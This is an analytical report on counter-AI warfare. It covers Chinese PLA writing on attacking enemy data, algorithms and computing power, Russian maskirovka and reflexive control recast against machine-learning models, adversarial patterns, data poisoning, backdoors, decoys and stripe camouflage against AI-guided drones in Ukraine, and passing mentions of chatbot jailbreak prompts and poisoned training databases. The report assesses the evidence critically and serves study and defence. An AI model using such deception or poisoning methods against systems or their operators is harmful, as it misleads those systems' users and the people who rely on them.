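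The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had directed its fire at these, and the firing had shown Red where Blue's guns were. The decoys at Zhurihe thus did more damage than the earlier calculation would suggest, because that calculation covered only the loss of the shell, and an army that shelled a decoy there could also lose the gun.

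The account shows that at least one PLA commander used deception against an opponent whose targeting included AI, and that someone considered the result worth publicising. It omits the date of the exercise, the number of decoys, how many real guns Blue hit and what the AI did. "AI-assisted targeting" could mean software that marks objects in images for people to judge, or software that assigns guns to targets. The losses were simulated, and the winning commander gave the explanation of the ruse.

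The largest omission is a comparison with human observers, who might have chosen the same targets if they had looked at the same decoys at night. In that case, the exercise would not show a weakness specific to AI. To test this, Blue would have to repeat the strike without the software and compare how many rounds landed on decoys each time. Even a clear difference would apply only to the system Blue used, which was presumably Chinese. An American system might have different weaknesses.

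A second report is even weaker evidence of counter-AI warfare. In August 2023, a drone regiment of the PLA Air Force added "real and fake targets" to its drills to train pilots to see through an enemy's deception. The drills took place 21 months before the scheme appeared, and nothing in the description involves AI, although Defense One presents them as the PLA putting its counter-AI ideas into action. The summary gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the pilots got any better at spotting decoys.

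Some Chinese research has the same defensive purpose. A 2024 study presents a method for underwater drones attacking a surface vessel to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys, which imitate the sound of a ship. Studies of air defence against aircraft approaching at very low altitude treat the problem as a mixture of decoys, deceptive signatures and recognition software. This work suggests that Chinese researchers expect opponents to deceive the PLA's machines too.

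### Training commanders to overrule AI

In April 2025, a month before the scheme appeared, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in their systems' training data. According to Defense One, the proposed remedy was to add deception to simulations and hold war games between people and machines, so that officers could practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officers and their tools. In the war games it describes, software quickly produces possible plans against a realistic enemy, and instructors examine when and why an officer overrules a wrong algorithm.

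Defense One writes that PLA leaders are already drilling their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong, but it names no unit and gives no results. Both items it describes are commentary on what training should include.

Results would be useful because an officer can overrule too much as well as too little. If rejecting bad advice always leads to a good decision and rejecting good advice always leads to a bad one, then

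$$\text{share of wrong decisions} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

where $e$ is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrules, and $f$ is the share of right recommendations that the officer overrules.

An officer who rejects half of the software's bad advice and a tenth of its good advice will make the wrong decision 14% of the time if the software is wrong 10% of the time, and would do better to always follow it. If an attack makes the software wrong 50% of the time, the same officer is wrong only 30% of the time. In general, overruling the software helps only when $ce > f(1-e)$, where $e$ is the software's error rate and $c$ and $f$ are the shares of bad and good advice that the officer rejects. The officer must therefore be more than nine times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice when the software is wrong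 10% of the time, but only has to be more likely to do so when it is wrong half the time.

Officers therefore need some idea of whether an enemy is interfering with their software, which a careful attacker will try to hide. If instructors record only when an officer catches a mistake, the most suspicious officers will get the highest marks, including those who reject good advice.

According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the PLA's requests to suppliers, the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. It would therefore be relying on those same officers to catch the software's mistakes. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that the success of operations using such systems depends on the quality of the users, because a model cannot take responsibility. He wants users to ask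 suitable questions, understand the limits of AI and settle who is accountable.

Other PLA researchers have proposed a standard AI curriculum, a library of worked examples of people and machines sharing a task, and software that adapts its recommendations to the user and the degree of uncertainty. One group suggested sending personnel to work temporarily on big national construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience. This might teach them to use AI, but they would not be working against an enemy trying to corrupt the data.

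*PLA Daily* has continued to argue that people must remain in charge. An October 2026 article, "Military Rules Before Algorithms", argued that technical superiority does not turn into combat power by itself, just as guns, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. Another, from 3 December 2026, credited algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling masses of information, but said that people should understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear final responsibility. This division of labour gives an officer limited protection against deception, because the machine still does the pattern recognition, which an attacker would try to corrupt. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the newspaper can keep its promise to commanders.

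### How PLA writers see their own weaknesses

PLA writers worry about attacks on their own AI's data, algorithms and computing power. *PLA Daily* carried a warning about poisoned data as early as 2020. Chapter 4 of the RAND study by Wang and colleagues collects more recent concerns. On algorithms, Bai, Zhang and Fang fear that an enemy could use backdoors in the PLA's systems. On computing power, Kang and Li of the PLA Army Engineering University fear attacks on computing centres and power plants. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have built a framework for rating how vulnerable different PLA systems are, and others are studying how to detect malicious code.

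The researchers also worry that they have too little data. Their AI needs real examples to cope with unpredictable battlefields, but sensors work poorly underwater and few underwater data sets exist. Complex air combat has also produced little real training data. The researchers propose collecting more data in varied conditions, measuring it in standard ways, and supplementing it with synthetic data from simulations. Where data remains scarce, they would use models with fewer adjustable weights or retrain existing models on small samples.

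Scarce data probably increases the danger from evasion more than the danger from poisoning. Planted examples are easier to find in a small collection, which can be checked by hand. But a model that has seen few situations is more likely to fail in a new one, and an opponent can create new ones on purpose. Synthetic data helps only as far as the simulation is realistic. If its designers assume that American ships always sail in certain formations, the American navy can gain an advantage by choosing others. Real data is limited too, because in peacetime the PLA can record only what its rivals let it see. This gives those rivals an opportunity like that of the army with the red stars.

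China's own military AI may be corrupted without any enemy action. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership. Software that relies on such reports would inherit the distortion. Models that flatter their users' biases, which *PLA Daily* has warned about, could make it worse.

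Wang and colleagues also found that PLA researchers worry about errors that arise without enemy action. Besides "information cocoons", these researchers discuss hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact. They also expect AI to make mistakes that no human would make, which users may overlook because they are hard to imagine. An attacker could look for such mistakes and provoke them. The RAND team found little attention to the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. This risk matters in counter-AI warfare because a country that discovers an attack on its targeting or warning systems may conclude that a larger attack is coming.

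Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng offered a more optimistic view in *PLA Daily* on 24 November 2026. They expect commanders to go from having too little information to having too much, and they want algorithms to remove the noise. The software would rate each item's reliability and timeliness, looking for matching features, unusual deviations and meaning, then give the commander a cleaned and ranked selection. They also describe soldiers, drones and command centres as a network of nodes that can each observe and judge. If an attack disabled a command node, the others would share information and maintain the basic cycle of perception and decision.

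This network would cope better with the destruction of a headquarters than with deception. A filter can learn to remove random clutter because it looks different from genuine reports, but a skilled deceiver designs false reports to pass the filter. The commander then sees them among the reports the software has marked as reliable. Zhang and Meng also want the system to update the picture of the battlefield at every node simultaneously. That helps surviving units continue after a strike, but it would spread a convincing false detection just as efficiently.

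Taiwanese officers are thinking about how to exploit such weaknesses. A 2026 article in a Taiwanese naval journal proposes using polluted data and deception to defeat the AI in the PLA's war games, and lists "Counter-AI" among its keywords. Corrupted war games could harm the PLA long before any battle by teaching its officers the wrong lessons. The attacker would first have to get false data into the games, which is difficult if they run on closed networks and use the PLA's own records.

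### Is the scheme doctrine?

The published evidence does not show that the three-part scheme is PLA doctrine. An article in *PLA Daily* carries official weight but is not an order, and the newspaper publishes many theory articles, typically four every Tuesday and Thursday, according to Takagi.

Defense One goes further and concludes that the PLA "defines the adversary's AI as a target set" and assigns work against each part. The examples in its article support only a weaker conclusion, that PLA writers define enemy AI this way, researchers study the methods, and some units train with decoys. None of the examples is an order assigning a unit to attack enemy AI. The closest to a binding text is recent guidance on how units must collect, label and track data that feeds into training scenarios and performance scores. That guidance concerns the PLA's own data, and Defense One does not say who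 issued it.

Chinese writing from 2026 shows continuing interest in attacking enemy AI but does not settle how to do it. In January, Pei Shuai (裴帅) and Shi Haiming (石海明) of the PLA National Defense University predicted that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important and that drones and counter-drone technology would develop like spear and shield. Their examples of counter-drone technology are mostly lasers, microwave weapons and interceptors, which destroy or disable a drone whatever software it runs.

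A *People's Daily* article from the same month, which Chinascope summarised in English, describes decoys that draw enemy fire while the real forces exploit gaps in the defence. It also claims that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from experimental theory to active deployment. Much of its advice is defensive, such as using radios that change frequency, spare communication links and mobile monitoring stations. *PLA Daily* itself was still publishing on both defence and offence in 2026, with articles on managing data under intelligentized conditions and on how intelligent technology changes attacks on command nodes.

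Evidence that counter-AI warfare is binding doctrine would have to come from texts that the PLA rarely publishes. The outline for joint operations that Xi approved in 2020, for example, is not public. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms (军语) may be a more accessible source. In late 2026, China Military Online, the PLA's news website, announced that the vocabulary of a new edition reflected a clear focus on preparing for war. An entry for counter-AI warfare in the dictionary would show that the PLA had officially adopted the concept.

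## What do Russian deception traditions offer against AI?

Most of what Russian military thinking offers against AI comes from two ideas that predate military AI. Maskirovka is the Russian term for concealment, imitation, feints and disinformation in support of military operations. Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory of feeding opponents information that leads them to make the choice one wants. Russian theorists developed both for use against people, so some of the methods carry over easily to machines and others hardly at all.

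### Maskirovka

The Russian army had a maskirovka school as early as 1904, according to *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004). *Maskirovka* (Borisov, 2024) adds that the Red Army included the school's principles in its 1933 field regulations. The word has since come to cover almost any kind of deception, but some Russian theorists want to limit it to concealment again and use *obman* ("deceit") as the general term.

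The Soviet offensive in Belarus in June 1944, Operation Bagration, used all four methods. Troops moved up at night and kept their radios silent (concealment). Far to the south, near Chișinău, other troops set out dummy tanks and guns and protected them with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols (imitation). The display suggested that a major attack would start there (a feint), while army newspapers on the Belarusian front printed articles only about defence (disinformation). The deception succeeded partly because it confirmed German commanders' existing belief that the main blow would fall south of Belarus. They had sent much of their armour there by the time the attack came.

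Concealment can also work against a recognition model, but the method differs. Soldiers hide a truck from people by making it look like its surroundings. A model can miss a truck that is obvious to a person if the features it has learned to recognise are hidden. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* described a Russian truck covered in black and white stripes from cab to wheels, to hide its contours from the optical systems of Hornet drones. Russian crews have also laid tyres on parked bombers, possibly for the same reason.

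Imitation changes more when the target is AI. The fighters over the dummy tanks helped convince the Germans that the tanks were real, because using fighters to protect plywood would seem wasteful. A model that scores one picture at a time can't make that inference, so the fighters wouldn't raise its score. Only software that combines many reports, or the officer who reads them, could treat the fighters as evidence.

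A feint needs an opponent that predicts what will happen next. Planning software may do this, as may an air defence system that calculates where a drone will fly, but a howitzer detector does not. Abrosimov, Dolgov and Mikhailova (2024), two of them from a weapons research centre of the Russian defence ministry, propose training a neural network to fly a drone swarm through defended airspace in formations that look chaotic to the defender. They say they want to make the enemy's decisions harder, which could apply to an officer or to automated fire control.

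Disinformation reaches AI systems mainly through text. Borisov describes trolls who alter large databases used by content-generating systems. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites may affect chatbots in a similar way.

Borisov, an outside analyst and doctoral researcher in Bucharest, extends maskirovka from flooding people's attention to flooding a machine's communication channels. The Russian paper *Camouflage as adversarial attacks on machine learning models* links concealment to machines in its title, but it appeared in a computing journal, not a military one.

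Borisov writes that maskirovka should vary so that statistical analysis can't pick it out, a traditional rule that applies particularly well to deceiving machines. If a factory gives every dummy gun the same seam, an enemy who photographs a few of them can train a model to reject them all.

### Reflexive control

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet researcher who later moved to the West, was the leading theorist of reflexive control from the 1960s. He defined it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another". The opponent still decides freely, but on grounds the deceiver has supplied. Unlike maskirovka, which can succeed if the enemy merely overlooks something, reflexive control succeeds only if the enemy makes a particular choice.

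Thomas gives the example of fake intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union paraded during the Cold War. The planners knew that foreign attachés would watch the parades and report in detail, and that Western intelligence would then look for confirmation. They therefore made the warheads look huge and planted further evidence for investigators to find. They wanted Western scientists to waste time looking for technology that didn't exist. To do this, the planners had to work out how the West was trying to understand them.

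Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military theorist whose 1995 article Thomas summarises, measured this kind of reasoning in degrees. A side that acts without considering its opponent has degree zero. A side that predicts its opponent, but assumes that the opponent isn't predicting it, has degree one. A side that allows for the opponent's own predictions has degree two, and so on.

Suppose a drone has fuel to search only one of two woods, and always spots a gun if it searches the right one. Its software has learned that guns usually stand near roads, so it always searches the roadside wood. A gun crew at degree zero parks wherever is convenient. If that is the roadside wood 80% of the time, the drone finds the gun 80% of the time. A crew at degree one works out the drone's habit, parks in the other wood and stays hidden every time. Engineers at degree two foresee this and send the drone to the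 other wood, which works until the crew foresees that as well. The engineers can also end the contest by having the software choose a wood at random, so that the drone finds the gun half the time whatever the crew predicts.

Reflexive control depends on predictability, and a model with fixed weights is about as predictable as an opponent can be. On Leonenko's scale it has degree zero, because it processes its input without estimating who arranged it or why. A deceiver needs only degree one to fool the model, but a higher degree to fool the engineers who retrain it and the officer who reads its output.

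### From a commander's mind to a model's weights

Leonenko writes that a commander separates true information from false with a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience, and that the deceiver's main task is to find its weak link. In a model, the weights act as the filter, and the weak links are learned regularities such as the sand behind the howitzer in the earlier example. But a model does not fear defeat or worry about its career, so the many traditional techniques that exploit these concerns do not work on it.

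The methods that Major General M. D. Ionov listed in 1995 show how much is lost. Ionov sorted them into four groups and wrote about human commanders, so applying them to software is an extrapolation:

- **Pressure** includes ultimatums, shows of force and ruthless acts. None of this affects a recognition model, though it may still affect the model's user.
- **False information** includes mock installations and documents "lost" on purpose. It carries over directly, provided that the false items contain the features the software responds to.
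- **Influencing the enemy's way of deciding** includes following a fixed routine in exercises and publishing a distorted doctrine. It can work on a model that learns from those exercises or texts, and is then a form of data poisoning.
- **Changing the time available** means forcing a hasty decision, for example by attacking without warning. A computer doesn't panic, but an overloaded one falls behind and a hurried user checks less.

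False data has to make the software produce the output the deceiver wants, and the user has to believe it. If software reports a bridging unit at a quiet stretch of river, a commander may ask why nobody has seen its trucks on the road. The deceiver may then need to put real trucks on the road to convince the commander, even though the software produced the report without them.

Russian authors themselves began to extend deception from people to machines. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that it was necessary to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. He called such systems "impassive in assessing what is occurring". He thought computers could hinder reflexive control, because fast and accurate processing can expose a trick, but might also help it, because a computer lacks human intuition. Both effects are plausible, since software that compares every report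 may detect that a unit is reported in two places at once, yet accept an absurd situation if the reports are consistent.

Thomas, an American analyst, developed this idea by dividing the target into two layers, the sensors that collect information and the people who interpret it. As an example of manipulating the sensors, he cites Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, whose decoys drew NATO fire. An AI model that sits between the two layers and does some of the interpreting doesn't easily fit this division.

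The term "reflexive control" also appears in Russian computer security. At a 2014 conference, Lavrova presented an "adaptive deception system" for reflexive control of an intruder. It places decoys in a computer network and tries to make the intruder's path through them as long as possible. Lavrova's intruder is human. The decoys might also waste the time of an AI agent, such as those the US Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, but that is a further inference.

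### Calculating the deception

The fullest Russian proposal for deceiving military AI is in Tikhanychev's *Battlefield informatization* (2024). According to the Russian original, Tikhanychev worked for Technoserv, a Moscow company, and the journal received the article in July 2021. Tikhanychev argues that existing deception methods were developed for use against people, and that an army that keeps to them will condemn itself to defeat. The proposal is to get false information into the enemy's command software through ordinary reconnaissance rather than hacking.

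Tikhanychev wants to treat the enemy's software as a black box and work backwards from the desired decision to the data that would produce it. One way to write this down is the Hoare triple, a notation from computer science:

$$\{P\}\; Q\; \{R\}$$

A Hoare triple means that if the statement $P$ is true before the program $Q$ runs, the statement $R$ is true when the program finishes. In Tikhanychev's use, $Q$ stands for the enemy's reconnaissance and command algorithms, $P$ for the data they receive, and $R$ for the result the deceiver wants. Part of $P$ is fixed, because the enemy will see some things whatever the deceiver does. The deceiver must choose the rest so that $Q$ leads to $R$. An evasion attack that alters a picture to fool a classifier solves the same kind of problem, but Tikhanychev's target is a whole headquarters.

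A deceiver who can show or hide 20 separate details, such as trains arriving at a certain station, has $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations to choose from. Testing them all on a copy of the enemy's software would take 12 days at one second each, and a good search method would need far fewer tests. Without a copy, the deceiver gets one attempt, against the real headquarters. Tikhanychev therefore proposes building a "digital portrait" of both sides and their surroundings, but admits that uncertain data makes this hard.

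Tikhanychev observes that developers of command systems seldom build the AI core themselves and that few ready-made ones are available, so an opponent can study the same products. The later American use of Claude through Maven fits this description, although a military version may behave differently from the public one.

The examples Tikhanychev offers as proof are weaker. He mentions patterns that defeat image recognition, ready-made prompts that switch ChatGPT into other modes, and American protesters who stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. The protesters could not have used the cones to send a car to an address of their choice. Reflexive control requires making a machine reach a chosen conclusion, which is much harder than making it fail.

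Tikhanychev describes the problem as new and the solution as very general. Calling the problem new is fair for headquarters software, though Leonenko had called for action against machines a quarter of a century earlier. The article is one specialist's proposal in a civilian journal and reports no experiment. Tikhanychev thinks it is too early to say whether anyone has used such methods in recent conflicts.

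### What military authors say about AI's weaknesses

Much of the other Russian military writing on these weaknesses is about protecting Russia's own AI. In 2021, Galkin and Stepanov published an article in *Military Thought*, Russia's main military theory journal, on the security of AI in military systems. Puranen and Kukkola cite it on the risks of using AI in combat, AI's effect on strategic stability, and the difficulty of building autonomous combat robots, which Russian authors expected to take 10 to 15 years. None of these points is a proposal for defeating an enemy's AI.

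Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola call the leading Russian theorist of military AI, comes closer in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (2021). The article lists eight problems, most of them legal or ethical, such as who should answer for a war crime that a machine commits. The fourth is protection against hackers who insert malicious programs to distort an AI system's behaviour. Burenok saw no convincing evidence for some specialists' expectation that a sufficiently powerful AI would repel such attacks itself.

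The fifth problem is "mental stability". Burenok fears that an AI resembling the human mind could suffer something like insanity under jamming, electromagnetic radiation, explosions or bullets. The comparison is a poor guide to how current models fail. A damaged camera or a jammed receiver gives a model input unlike its training data, and the model may then produce wrong output with high confidence, even though its calculations run normally. Burenok asks only how to make the systems safe, but an opponent could read both problems as suggestions for attack.

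Robustness tests can likewise be used for both defence and attack. At the Mozhaisky Military-Space Academy in St Petersburg, Vandyshev, Zhitikhin and Menisov built a small-arms recognition model and tools for attacking it. Like Western researchers, they list physical evasion, backdoors, data poisoning and reverse-engineering among the main threats. They want to use the attacks to retrain models and make them more resistant. The tools don't depend on the tested system's hardware or software, so in principle they could also be used to attack someone else's system.

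Other military institutions have studied the defensive side. Nikolaev and Abramov of the Military University of Radioelectronics classify the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military command and propose indicators to measure them. Researchers from the Military Academy of Communications contributed to a 2024 presentation on threats to intelligent systems and ways to protect them at RusCrypto, a Russian information security conference.

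Civilian researchers study many of the same topics. *Logic of deception in machine learning* (Grusho, Grusho and colleagues, 2024) examines poisoned training data. *Exploiting artificial neural networks machine learning errors for attacks on AI systems* (Gavrilenko and Gavrilenko, 2021) concludes that nobody can build trustworthy AI within the current approach to neural networks.

In *Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems*, Prokofiev (2025) warns that autonomous weapons are vulnerable to hacking and false signals, and that people tend to believe a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. The article relies heavily on the Swedish institute SIPRI and on a RAND survey of 29 specialists. A Russian article on AI's weaknesses may therefore reflect what its author has read in English more than Russian military plans.

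### Electronic warfare and disorganisation

The clearest Russian military statement of AI as a target comes from electronic warfare. In *Study of the One-Pixel adversarial attack on neural networks effectiveness*, Kupryashkin, of the Air Force Academy in Voronezh, notes that space radars are of great interest to jamming specialists. Neural networks increasingly interpret the radars' images, and such networks are sensitive to inputs crafted to mislead them. Kupryashkin expects countermeasures that exploit this weakness to emerge.

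The study examines an attack that changes a single pixel. This is easy in a digital file, but to do it to a satellite, an attacker would have to use a reflector or transmitter on the ground to create a bright point at the right place in the image. A strong signal may also spread over several pixels. Still, the idea naturally extends a Russian speciality, from jamming a radar's signal to corrupting how software interprets it.

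Russian forces invest in electronic warfare because it suits a weaker power, as the London think tank Chatham House explained in 2021. Most American and NATO weapons depend on satellite communications, GPS or fast data links, and a jammer can cost far less than the system it disrupts. Russia had little prospect of matching the United States in AI itself. Between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers did, and 42 times as many on computer vision.

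Russian theorists call the wider aim disorganisation, which means disrupting the enemy's command so that its forces can no longer act together. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, a study for the US European Command, lists it among the Russian concepts that Western analysts seldom discuss. Its appeal is that partial disruption compounds across several steps. If a strike depends on four steps (a drone's report, the software's ranking, the commander's order and the battery's response) and each succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed 81% of the time. If jamming and false data cut each step's success rate to 70%, that figure falls to 24%. The attacker doesn't have to disable any single step completely or steer the enemy towards a particular decision.

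Disorganisation therefore requires much less knowledge than reflexive control. It also applies to AI, even without an explicit reference to it, because the software is one more step in the chain. Chatham House suggests that Russia could combine electronic warfare with deception and reflexive control for a greater effect, but this is a Western inference, not a description of a Russian plan.

Russia also uses AI in its own electronic warfare. According to Russian news reports, the RB-109A Bylina automatically selects radios, radars and satellites to jam, decides how to jam them, and sends orders to the jamming stations. Observers saw it in eastern Ukraine in 2018. Experts quoted in the newspaper *Izvestiya* expected it to raise efficiency by 40% to 50%. An opponent could try to mislead it with decoy transmitters.

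Jamming, the traditional approach, is less effective against drones with machine vision, because they can finish an attack after losing the link to the pilot. The defender then has to destroy the drone, blind its camera or fool its model. This would help explain why Russian forces, which have powerful jammers, are also painting stripes on trucks.

### Why Russia has no separate theory of counter-AI warfare

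Russian authors tend to fit AI into theories they already have. Puranen and Kukkola find seven core assumptions in Russian writing on AI: AI will improve command, robots will do more of the fighting, AI can offset a stronger opponent's advantages, information superiority decides wars, AI will greatly increase military power, AI affects nuclear deterrence, and technological independence is part of a great power's sovereignty. Most of these closely resemble older Russian ideas about computers and information.

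Western scholars often say that Russia sees AI as a cheap, asymmetric answer to expensive American technology. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian authors seldom say this outright, though it is implicit in how they write about AI. The idea also usually concerns what Russia could do with its own AI. A cheap attack on American AI would be a different proposal, though it follows the same logic.

Chinese theorists expect a new form of war, but Russian authors are less ambitious. They mostly give AI a supporting role in command, show little interest in merging people with machines, and say little about new kinds of units. They also see AI more as a threat and less as an opportunity. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian thought treats AI as "a tool of disruption and disorganisation", but not necessarily as something that transforms war.

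This habit predates the current interest in AI. *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought* (Yüksel, 2023) covers 1990 to 2010 and draws partly on 43 articles in *Military Thought*. Reformers wanted to import American ideas such as network-centric warfare, in which data links join all units into one system. Senior traditionalists reinterpreted these ideas through established Russian concepts, a process Yüksel calls "Russianizing". Reflexive control was one of the concepts that survived.

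Russia has no known published doctrine for attacking enemy AI, and no public counterpart to the Chinese scheme of attacking data, algorithms and computing power together. The AI concept its defence ministry adopted in 2022 covers the use of AI in Russia's own forces. Russian forces may still attack enemy AI, but their orders might use terms such as camouflage, radio-electronic suppression or disorganising command, so an analyst who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss them.

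### Is reflexive control overrated?

Critics of reflexive control can point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian theorists argued before the war that information could have effects similar to those of conventional or even nuclear weapons, and that manipulation and surprise might make fighting unnecessary. Russia then invaded with forces prepared for a short campaign. The Ukrainian government did not fall, the army fought, and Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks. Despite its long tradition of modelling opponents, Russia had badly misjudged Ukraine. Some Russian authors now call the conflict a "watershed war" that contradicts earlier theory.

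While the theorists put their faith in manipulation, the Russian armed forces kept preparing for conventional and nuclear war. The historical evidence for reflexive control was already weak before 2022. Thomas's 2004 article presents the 1995 bombing of a Sarajevo market as a memorable example, on the theory that someone staged it to look like a Serbian attack. A UN tribunal later found that the shell came from Bosnian Serb positions.

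In another of Thomas's cases, from October 1993, opponents of President Yeltsin had occupied the Russian parliament building. The security services let protesters capture a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation about storming the building and killing the speaker of parliament. Within minutes, the occupiers' leaders urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. The account comes from an interior ministry lieutenant, and the leaders might have made the same appeal without the broadcast.

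Some Russians believe the United States used reflexive control on the Soviet Union by luring it into a ruinous arms race with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s. Prokofiev describes a similar danger with AI, in which a state mistakes a rival's fake autonomous weapon for a real one and spends more on its own weapons. The theory of reflexive control is hard to test because almost any costly mistake can be explained as the result of someone's successful manipulation.

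Machines are in some ways better targets for this kind of deception than governments. The Kremlin could not rehearse its 2022 invasion on a copy of Ukrainian society, but an army that has captured a drone can show its model a thousand dummy guns and count the alerts. The results will stay much the same until the model is updated. The failure in 2022 is therefore little reason to expect Russian decoys to fail against a detector.

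It is a much stronger reason to doubt the more ambitious plan of steering an enemy headquarters through its software. A person still makes the final decision there, influenced by politics, morale and information the deceiver can't see. The deceiver's own staff must also report honestly on whether the plan is working. In 2022, Russian leaders appear to have heard mostly what they wanted to hear about Ukraine, and a digital portrait built from similar reports would have the same flaws.

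## What has worked against military AI in war and in trials?

The war in Ukraine is the largest source of evidence, because both armies deceive each other constantly and fly drones with recognition software. Most of that evidence is about deceiving people or radars. A case counts as a success against AI only if a source in a position to know shows that an AI system was the target and made the mistake the deceiver wanted.

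### Decoys that fool radars and people

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones into its long-range attacks on Ukraine. Two of these, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small drone look like an armed Shahed. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that about half of the drones in these attacks are decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

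A defender that fires one $500,000 missile at each of 50 decoys in a swarm spends $25 million to destroy equipment worth at most $500,000. Using Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drones instead would cost $125,000, which may be less than the decoys cost. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

These decoys clearly work, but they may not be fooling AI. The lens changes the radar echo itself, so an experienced operator looking at the screen could make the same mistake as a classifier. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post and founded a company that develops decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". His admission is more credible because his company would benefit from the opposite claim. He suspects that a false signature works best the first time the enemy sees it, before the enemy has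 confirmed examples to train on.

The deception that Maurin observed fooled people rather than AI. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that his side hoped to occupy the next day. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The call had revealed who held the position. A month earlier, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines and played recordings of Ukrainian voices before an attack by ground robots. The recordings were also meant for Russian soldiers to hear, though *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) presents the attack as a sign of how war is changing.

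Ryan and Singer also note that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine examine deception. Both successes and failures against AI may therefore have gone unrecorded.

### How jamming created a new target

Jamming has had a clearer effect on military AI, although it began as an attack on radio links. A remotely piloted drone is of little use when jamming stops its pilot from seeing through its camera or steering it, so drone makers on both sides have moved some of the pilot's work into software on the drone.

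The Russian Tyuvik, a light attack drone, is an example. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports their claim that the drone can strike a target without further help once an operator has chosen it. The autopilot uses preloaded maps and image recognition, so it needs neither satellite navigation nor a link to the pilot.

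Ukraine has used the American-made Hornet drone, which costs a reported $6,000, since the spring of 2026. According to RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Ukraine uses such drones against Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

Accounts differ on how much the Hornet drone does on its own. Khomenko, in *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, describes footage from April 2026 of a Hornet with an automated targeting system hitting trucks. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. This matters to anyone trying to deceive the drone, because a person watching the video can recognise a truck that the model has missed, but only if the drone is still sending video and the person has time to look.

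Jamming therefore succeeded against the pilot's link and gave both armies a reason to rely on machine vision.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted with black and white stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes at least two designs, one of roughly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint usually covers the wheels and tyres too.

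The zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine were probably meant to confuse AI. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that pro-Russian bloggers described them as an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems, and it is hard to think of another purpose for paint that makes a truck so conspicuous to people. But a blogger's caption is weaker evidence of intent than an order or a statement from the unit that painted the trucks.

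No public evidence shows that the stripes have fooled a drone. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector that had no such patterns in its training data. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that they might work better than many people realise. Both were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither had tested the Hornet's software. Brave1 said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but gave no details.

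Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier, he says, and the Russians could then change the paint. Newdick raises the possibility that Ukraine could instead train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The Hornets fly over roads that civilian and military vehicles share, so the stripes might even make it easier to tell a military truck from a civilian one, which is a difficult part of the task. Which side gains depends on how quickly Ukraine updates its models and how many patterns Russia is willing to paint.

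Distance probably limits the effect too. Suppose a drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground as wide as the drone's distance from it. At 100 metres, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres, so a stripe 25 centimetres wide takes up five pixels. At 500 metres, the same stripe takes up one pixel, and neighbouring stripes start to blur into grey. An 8-metre truck would still be about 31 pixels long, but its stripes would work mostly as a change of colour. Newdick thinks the aim is to avoid detection while the drone is still searching, which may be when the pattern is least clear in the camera's image.

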